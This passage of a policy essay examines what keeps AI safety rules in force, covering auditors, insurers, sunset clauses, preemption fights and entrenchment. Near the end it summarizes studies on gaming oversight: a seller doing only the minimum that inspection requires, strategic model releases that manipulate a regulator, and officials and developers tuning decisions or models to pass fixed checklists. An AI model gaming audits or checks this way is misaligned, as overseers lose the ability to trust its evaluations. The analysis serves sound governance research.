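| 1 | Fees for faster review | Six renewals of US drug-approval fees | Speed |
| 2 | Substitutes and sequencing | Ozone treaty; mixed results in climate policy | Replacing the harmful product |
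| 3 | Insurers | State Farm's lawsuit over airbags | Fewer accidents |
| 4 | Auditors and compliance staff | Growth of the privacy profession, with little political defense | Completed reports |
| 5 | Early independent agency | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, reduced but not abolished | Running the agency |
| 6 | Licensed private regulators | Game models; FINRA as a partial precedent | Keeping developers as clients and a license from the state |
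| 7 | Splitting the industry | Zingales's argument about banks | No direct payment |

The order would be different for a legislator deciding what to do about AI now. Drug-style fees rank first but need an approval system that no American state has, and nobody has yet found a clear substitute product. Audits rank fourth but are already in law, and the Gujarat experiment on them is the strongest single piece of evidence in this field, although it measures whether auditors tell the truth, not whether they defend the rule.

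Auditors whom developers choose and pay are the most likely to keep a rule in place after it has stopped working, because they earn the same fee whether or not the audit prevents anything. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) shows how a seller of AI systems could fully comply with such a rule while doing too little about safety. In the paper's model, the seller becomes exactly as open to inspection as the rule requires. In one worked example, where customers find it hard to switch sellers and no independent auditor has a right of access, the seller reduces the risk of harm from 60 percent to 37 percent, though removing it entirely would be best for society. When customers can switch easily and independent auditors have strong rights of access, the risk falls to zero.

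Fees and independence can similarly keep an agency going when it does little good. An agency funded to meet deadlines may keep its budget by meeting them, even if it has too little time to find a dangerous flaw. An agency protected from abolition can survive with almost nothing to do. Licensed private regulators pose the same risk wherever the government can't check their work.

Insurers and makers of substitutes need the rule to change what companies do, so they are harder to satisfy with the appearance of compliance. An insurer loses money if accidents continue, at least up to the limit of its policies, and DuPont would have lost sales if competitors had kept selling CFCs while claiming to obey the treaty. AI safety has few supporters of this kind so far, and the audit laws of 2026 will mostly create supporters who can be satisfied with appearances unless legislators change who chooses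 and pays the auditors.

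## Legal form, expiry dates and updating

A rule with few supporters may still last if it is hard to repeal. President Trump ended the 2023 federal order on AI with one signature. To repeal a federal statute, he would have needed a majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate. Someone designing a regime with few auditors, insurers or other defenders might therefore choose a legal form that is hard to repeal.

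### How long laws usually last

The best evidence on how long laws survive comes from close referendums. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff traced more than 800 policies that American states had put to such votes since 1900. He compared policies that won by up to 2.5 percentage points with policies that lost by up to 2.5 points. The two groups had almost equal support from voters, so any lasting difference probably came from the result itself. A century later, just under 80 percent of the narrow winners were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of the narrow losers, many of which had passed at a later attempt.

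If 80 percent of policies last a century, only about 0.2 percent are lost each year on average. A policy's subject and estimated importance made little difference. Smaller samples of legislation and of referendums in other countries showed a similar pattern, although Congress often passed a weaker version of a bill that had failed.

Freitas-Groff thinks policies last mainly because people stop paying attention to them after the vote. He found no sign that policies changed people's minds or built their own support over time, which fits poorly with the theory of policy feedback. Policies that affected more people directly, or that got more news coverage before the vote, were less likely to last. AI rules are therefore less likely to last than the average policy decided by referendum, because public interest in AI is still growing.

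Federal programs are less secure. In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked every domestic program that the US government created between 1971 and 2003. A program was more likely to die when the party balance in Congress had shifted since its creation. These programs need money every year, which gives opponents regular chances to cut them. But SB 53 costs California very little, so in that respect it is more like a typical referendum policy than a federal program.

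### What legal form can protect

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the House, the Senate and the president each independently have a 60 percent chance of favoring an AI rule when someone reopens the question.

| Legal form | Condition for survival | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president favors it | 60% |
| Permanent statute | At least one of the three favors it | 94% |
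| Statute that is about to expire | All three favor renewing it | 22% |

The rule has the same support in every row. It is safest as a permanent statute, which its opponents can repeal only if all three agree. It is weakest with an expiry date, because its supporters then need all three to agree to renew it.

If one party controls all three and they always agree, the difference disappears and the chance of survival is 60 percent in every row. Legal form therefore protects a rule mainly when power is divided, as it will be in Washington from January 2027, with a Democratic Congress and a Republican president. The Senate's 60-vote requirement gives a statute some protection even under one-party control, but not against budget laws like the one that cut the clean-energy credits.

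### Five AI cases

| Case | Legal form | Outcome | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI | Presidential order | Revoked January 2025 | Change of government |
| US AI Safety Institute | Office without its own statute | Renamed June 2025 | Change of government altered its mission; developers' support helped it survive |
| EU rules for high-risk AI | EU regulation | Postponed to December 2027 or later | Unreadiness, reinforced by lobbying |
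| Canada's AI bill | Bill | Lapsed January 2025 | Unreadiness |
| Colorado AI Act | State statute | Postponed, then replaced in May 2026 | Organized opposition |

The Republican platform of 2024 promised to repeal the executive order, and Trump did so on his first day in office. Repeal required no vote that the order's supporters could try to win, so opponents did not need a new campaign after the election.

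Trump could easily have closed the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up in the Commerce Department in 2023 to test advanced models, because Congress had never given it a statute. But in October 2024 more than 60 companies and other organizations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had asked Congress to make it permanent. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and emphasized American innovation and national security. The House draft of June 2026 would put the center into law under a director appointed by the commerce secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The institute had very weak legal protection, but it was useful to developers and adaptable enough for a new government to keep.

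The EU's AI Act has much stronger protection, and Kolt and colleagues expected it to be difficult to amend. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, and the EU did so before they had applied. The technical standards that companies needed to show compliance weren't finished, and many member states hadn't set up their authorities. More than 40 companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had also lobbied in July 2025 for a two-year pause. The lack of readiness seems to explain better than lobbying why the rules were delayed at all, since even their supporters would have struggled to tell a company how to comply. Lobbying may help explain why the delay was so long.

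Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government introduced in June 2022, left many important duties for later regulations to define. The minister responsible proposed large amendments more than a year later. The bill had few enthusiastic defenders and was still in committee when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament in January 2025, which ended it. The Liberals won the next election but didn't bring the bill straight back, so a change of governing party can't explain its failure.

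Colorado's law of May 2024 required companies to take reasonable care that AI used for important decisions, such as hiring, didn't discriminate. The governor signed it with public reservations and asked legislators to improve it. Technology companies and other businesses kept pressing for changes, and in August 2025 the legislature moved the start date from February to June 2026. The legislature then replaced the law a month before it was due to start, as Gaikwad and colleagues note. Democrats controlled the state throughout, so a change of government doesn't explain the delay or the replacement.

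These cases aren't a fair sample, because each is known for having changed or failed. SB 53, the EU's rules for general-purpose models and the chip export licenses are still in force. But three of the five cases involve duties that had never applied to anyone. Scheffler (2024) found something similar in the Affordable Care Act, where Congress and the courts removed or reduced several major provisions, some before they took effect. He traces this partly to "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", in which choices that help a law pass make it easier to dismantle later.

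Congress passed the Affordable Care Act's tax on expensive health plans in 2010 with a start date of 2018, postponed it twice, and repealed it in 2019 without collecting it. The late start made the tax easier to accept but gave opponents years to organize. Illinois has taken a similar risk by delaying its AI audits until 2028.

### Preemption as a threat and an upgrade

Preemption is the greatest legal danger to state AI laws. Congress can set a floor, which is a minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which stops them from going further. A ceiling can weaken safety rules if the federal duties are light, or strengthen them if Congress extends serious duties to the many states that have none.

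#### The attempts of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, in the bill that also cut clean-energy credits. LawAI, a legal think tank, describes the plan as replacing those laws with "essentially nothing". The Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican leaders tried again that November. They considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes, but dropped the idea within weeks. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quoted Senate Majority Leader John Thune as saying the two sides were "kind of dug in". Well-funded campaign networks backed both sides.

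Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't itself cancel a state statute. The privacy group EPIC has contested each federal move since then, arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). An agency can sometimes preempt state law, but only with power Congress has given it.

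The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026 offered federal duties in exchange for a three-year override of some state AI laws. Roll Call reported that the override would cover laws on developing models but not laws on their use. DLA Piper concluded that it could preempt the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that it would also block a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and describes objections from industry, civil society and labor. LawAI opposed the draft as written but thought a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

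On 23 July the sponsors introduced the part about advanced models as the FRONTIER Act. It imposes duties on transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, with heavier duties for larger developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors present the bill as a uniform national standard that would avoid a patchwork of state rules. Congress had not enacted the bill by the November election.

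The new Congress will be more interested in regulation, but Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the president, who prefers light regulation, could still veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees this as a chance for modest regulation. A bill that imposes federal duties and preempts state laws may have the best prospects, since Trump wants preemption and many Democrats want stronger duties.

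#### Whether a patchwork creates support for a national rule

Gaikwad and colleagues cite a count of state AI laws that rose from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024. These laws could lead companies that oppose regulation to support it, if they come to prefer one national rule to many state rules.

How much developers want a national rule depends on how different the state laws are. Suppose complying with one state's law costs a developer $20 million a year. Another state's law adds $20 million if it is different, but only $1 million if it is identical. A national rule that replaced all the state laws would cost $50 million.

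| | Ten different laws | Ten identical laws |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the state laws | $200 million | $29 million |
| Cost of the national rule | $50 million | $50 million |
| Developer's gain from the national rule | $150 million | −$21 million |

New York matched California's definitions, which made its law easier to comply with but gave developers less reason to seek a federal law. Illinois's audit duty makes compliance harder and gives them more reason to seek one. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* places the Obernolte–Trahan draft a few weeks after Illinois passed its bill. That timing is consistent with state laws prompting Congress to act, though the sponsors had been interested in AI for years.

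The history of car pollution regulation is encouraging. California adopted the first limits on exhaust in the 1960s, and carmakers feared that every state would write its own. They accepted federal standards in return for preemption of state standards, with an exception for California. In 1970 Congress made the federal standards far stricter than the industry wanted. By then the companies couldn't easily argue that the federal government shouldn't set them.

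Food labels are a less encouraging precedent. Vermont's law on labeling genetically modified food took effect on 1 July 2016. Within a month, Congress overrode it with a national standard that let companies use a scannable code instead of words on the package. In data privacy, about 20 states had passed broad laws by the end of 2025. Companies had long asked for a national law, but Congress still had not agreed on whether to override the states.

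A patchwork of state laws therefore makes companies want a national rule, but not necessarily a strong one. Supporters of regulation have leverage from state laws only while those laws would stay in force if Congress did nothing. The 2025 moratorium would have removed that leverage for ten years. The override would remove it for three years, after which companies would have to win another vote to keep the states out. During those three years, however, AI could change a lot, and state offices could lose the staff and expertise they had begun to build.

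### Entrenchment and ordinary stability

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than an ordinary rule of its kind. A California statute that the Legislature could repeal only by a two-thirds vote would be entrenched. SB 53 isn't entrenched, because an ordinary majority can repeal it.

A rule can be stable or self-reinforcing without being entrenched. The result of an old referendum may last because nobody cares enough to reopen it. If SB 53 reinforced itself by making testing cheaper, the Legislature could still repeal it as easily as before. Conversely, a two-thirds requirement could keep a law in place even if everyone stopped obeying it.

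American legislatures generally can't bind their successors by ordinary statute, but voters can sometimes bind a legislature. When Californians approved a data privacy law by ballot measure in 2020, they allowed the Legislature to amend it by majority vote only in ways that further its purpose, so weakening it requires the voters' approval. An AI safety measure could include the same clause, although companies would argue in court about whether a change weakened it.

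Entrenching a rule is risky when the rule refers to a fast-changing technology. If voters had entrenched a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, California might now need another ballot measure to cover the capable models below it. A one-way clause, which lets legislators strengthen the law but not weaken it, would help here because they could lower the threshold themselves. But it would make it harder for the state to drop a useless test.

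### Expiry dates

In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, and that every law should lapse after 19 years. He estimated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any given time would be dead by then. Madison replied that regular lapses would create uncertainty and provoke factions that might not otherwise have formed. Much of the modern debate about sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, covers the same points.

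A sunset clause forces legislators to review a rule they wrote with little information. Without one, a useless rule can last for decades through inattention or, as in Coate and Morris's model, because companies have made investments based on it. An expiry date can also help a bill pass, since doubtful legislators can treat the law as a trial. The National Taxpayers Union's *Reform Legislation Would Help Sunset Outdated Federal Programs* supports a gentler version, in which a bipartisan commission would review federal agencies in turn and recommend whether to keep, reorganize or end each one.

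Critics of sunset clauses reply that every review is another chance to dismantle the rule. In the example of the House, the Senate and the president, replacing a permanent statute with an expiring one cut the chance of survival from 94 percent to 22 percent. These figures probably exaggerate the danger, because a legislator who would never have voted for a new rule may hesitate to let an existing one lapse. But the danger grows with each renewal. A rule with an 80 percent chance of surviving each renewal would have about a 33 percent chance of surviving five.

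The American record suggests that expiry dates favor policies with organized defenders. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress set 16 surveillance provisions to expire in 2005. Security agencies wanted to keep them, and in 2006 Congress made 14 permanent. Drug companies similarly help to renew the fees that pay for faster drug reviews. But Congress let the 1994 ban on assault weapons expire at its ten-year limit, even though polls showed majority support for it.

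A law can also expire for reasons unrelated to its merits. A 2015 law that protected companies that shared information about cyberattacks had support in both parties but lapsed in October 2025, when Congress failed to fund the government on time. Congress revived it six weeks later. An AI safety rule could lapse in the same way, and a developer could release a dangerous model before lawmakers renewed it.

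Safety rules have few organized defenders, so they are poorly suited to automatic expiry dates. A legislature can get most of the benefit of an expiry date by requiring a review and leaving the rule in force unless it votes to change it. California does something similar by asking a state agency for yearly advice on whom SB 53 should cover. Expiry dates make more sense for provisions whose beneficiaries can defend their own interests, such as preemption or a legal defense for certified developers.

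### Updating without starting again

Kolt and colleagues argue that AI rules should respond continually to new evidence while preserving their overall aims. They also think governments may need to act before they understand a risk well, because intervention may no longer work once a harm has spread. They compare this to closing borders during a pandemic. Rules made this early will contain more mistakes, so their designers have more reason to make them easy to correct.

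A law can fix a duty and let an agency adjust the details. Under the Clean Air Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency must set air quality standards that protect public health, and must review the figures every five years. The old figure stays in force until the agency replaces it. The annual limit for fine particles fell from 15 micrograms per cubic meter in 1997 to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024. But in November 2025 the agency, under a new administration, asked a court to strike down the latest figure. Whoever controls the agency can loosen the details, although the duty to protect public health still constrains them.

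The law might require AI developers to keep the risk of a catastrophe low, with an agency choosing the tests. This would solve much of the problem of outdated thresholds, but it would also give the agency room to expand its mission and would make appointments to it more valuable to the industry.

#### Rules that tighten by default

A legislature can instead write a rule that becomes stricter on a set date unless legislators vote otherwise. For example, a compute threshold might fall by half every two years. Supporters of the stricter rule would then benefit from deadlock, and developers would have to win a vote to stop the change.

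Congress has tried this in other fields with mixed results. A 1997 law automatically cut Medicare's payments to doctors whenever spending grew too fast. Doctors are well organized, and Congress overrode the cuts 17 times before abolishing the formula in 2015. The Affordable Care Act created a board whose plans for Medicare savings would have taken effect unless Congress replaced them. Congress abolished it in 2018 before anyone had served on it.

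Between 1988 and 2005, independent commissions proposed five lists of US military bases to close. Each list took effect unless Congress rejected all of it, which Congress never did. Most members had no base on a given list, and those who did couldn't remove it without defeating the whole list.

A falling compute threshold looks more like the Medicare formula, because it would repeatedly threaten the same few developers, who can afford to lobby before every deadline. The EU postponed its high-risk duties, which were also due to begin automatically. A tightening default is more likely to hold if each step is small and companies can plan for it, or if the step is packaged with things they want.

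#### Manipulating a rule that responds

A regulator that always adjusts its rules to new models can become harmfully predictable. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, studied this with data from about 80,000 simulated games in which 13 language models bargained, negotiated and tried to persuade one another. In the study, a regulator chose the rules that made the results fairest or most efficient, and chose again whenever a new model became available.

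Shapira and colleagues found that after 43 to 53 percent of model releases, the old rules were no longer the best ones, which supports frequent updating. But they also found that a party could gain by releasing a model that nobody would end up using. In one example, Alice and Bob initially earn 0.49 and 0.50. Alice releases a model that would make the current market less fair if she used it, so the regulator changes the rules to limit the damage. Under the new rules neither side uses the model, but Alice earns 0.52 and Bob 0.46.

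Letting the regulator ban a model often made this worse. In bargaining games with a regulator that wanted fairness, some changes raised one side's payoff and lowered the other's. The share of those changes that arose this way rose from 25 percent to about 41 percent when the regulator could ban a model. The study covers markets where AI agents trade and leaves out regulators with incomplete information, so its figures don't carry over to safety rules, though the mechanism might. A developer could announce a product it never intended to sell to get a testing standard changed in its favor. A regulator that updated its rules on a published schedule and asked who gained from each change would be harder to manipulate than one that reacted to every release.

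### Later voters and later governments

Even a well-designed rule faces a democratic objection if lawmakers make it hard to change. Voters in 2026 know less about AI than voters in 2036 will, and have no obvious right to decide for them. Entrenchment is also tempting for a party that expects to lose the next election. Preemption raises a related problem because it takes decisions away from state voters who may want stricter rules than Congress does.

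Advocates of safety rules can reply that leaving later voters free to repeal a rule doesn't help them if a disaster has already happened. Legislators can repeal a mistaken testing requirement that wastes money, but they can't undo an engineered pandemic. This is a good argument for making some protections harder to remove, though not for entrenching every detail. It is also open to abuse, because almost any group can describe its preferred policy as a defense of future generations. The argument is strongest for rules that keep later choices open, such as a duty to test a model before release, and weakest for those that decide who may build AI.

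Later governments may also misuse a regime they inherit. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, models a government that uses AI to make administrative decisions and standardizes the checks on those decisions so that others can audit them. Auditing makes open lawbreaking riskier. But officials in a later government can learn exactly what passes the checks, and then adjust an abusive decision until it passes. In a simplified version of the model, the chance that an abusive government succeeds is

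F = 1 − (1 − A) × e^(−kxs)

where A is the chance that open abuse succeeds, s is how standardized the checks are, x is how much of the government's work goes through them, and k reflects how easily officials can exploit them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is 0.4 × (1 − s)² and that k times x is 0.3.

| Standardization (s) | Open abuse succeeds | Quiet abuse succeeds | At least one succeeds |
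|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 14% | 23% |
| 0.64 | 5% | 17% | 22% |
| 1 | 0% | 26% | 26% |

Some standardization is very useful, but too much makes abuse easier. Peterson also finds that a later democratic government may repair only part of the system, because rebuilding it costs too much.

The paper is theoretical and concerns AI used inside government, not rules for AI developers. A similar problem could still arise if a licensing agency approved models using a fixed checklist. A president who wanted to punish one developer and favor another could learn which findings would stand up in court, and the paperwork would look normal. Developers could also train their models to pass the checklist.

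Peterson would let outsiders see and challenge decisions but stop insiders from trying one version after another until something passes. Reforms often allow both. An AI agency could publish its reasons and allow quick appeals, while keeping its evaluators independent of the officials who decide on releases and changing some of its tests without notice. Unannounced changes would make compliance less predictable for honest developers, who could reasonably complain to the legislature.
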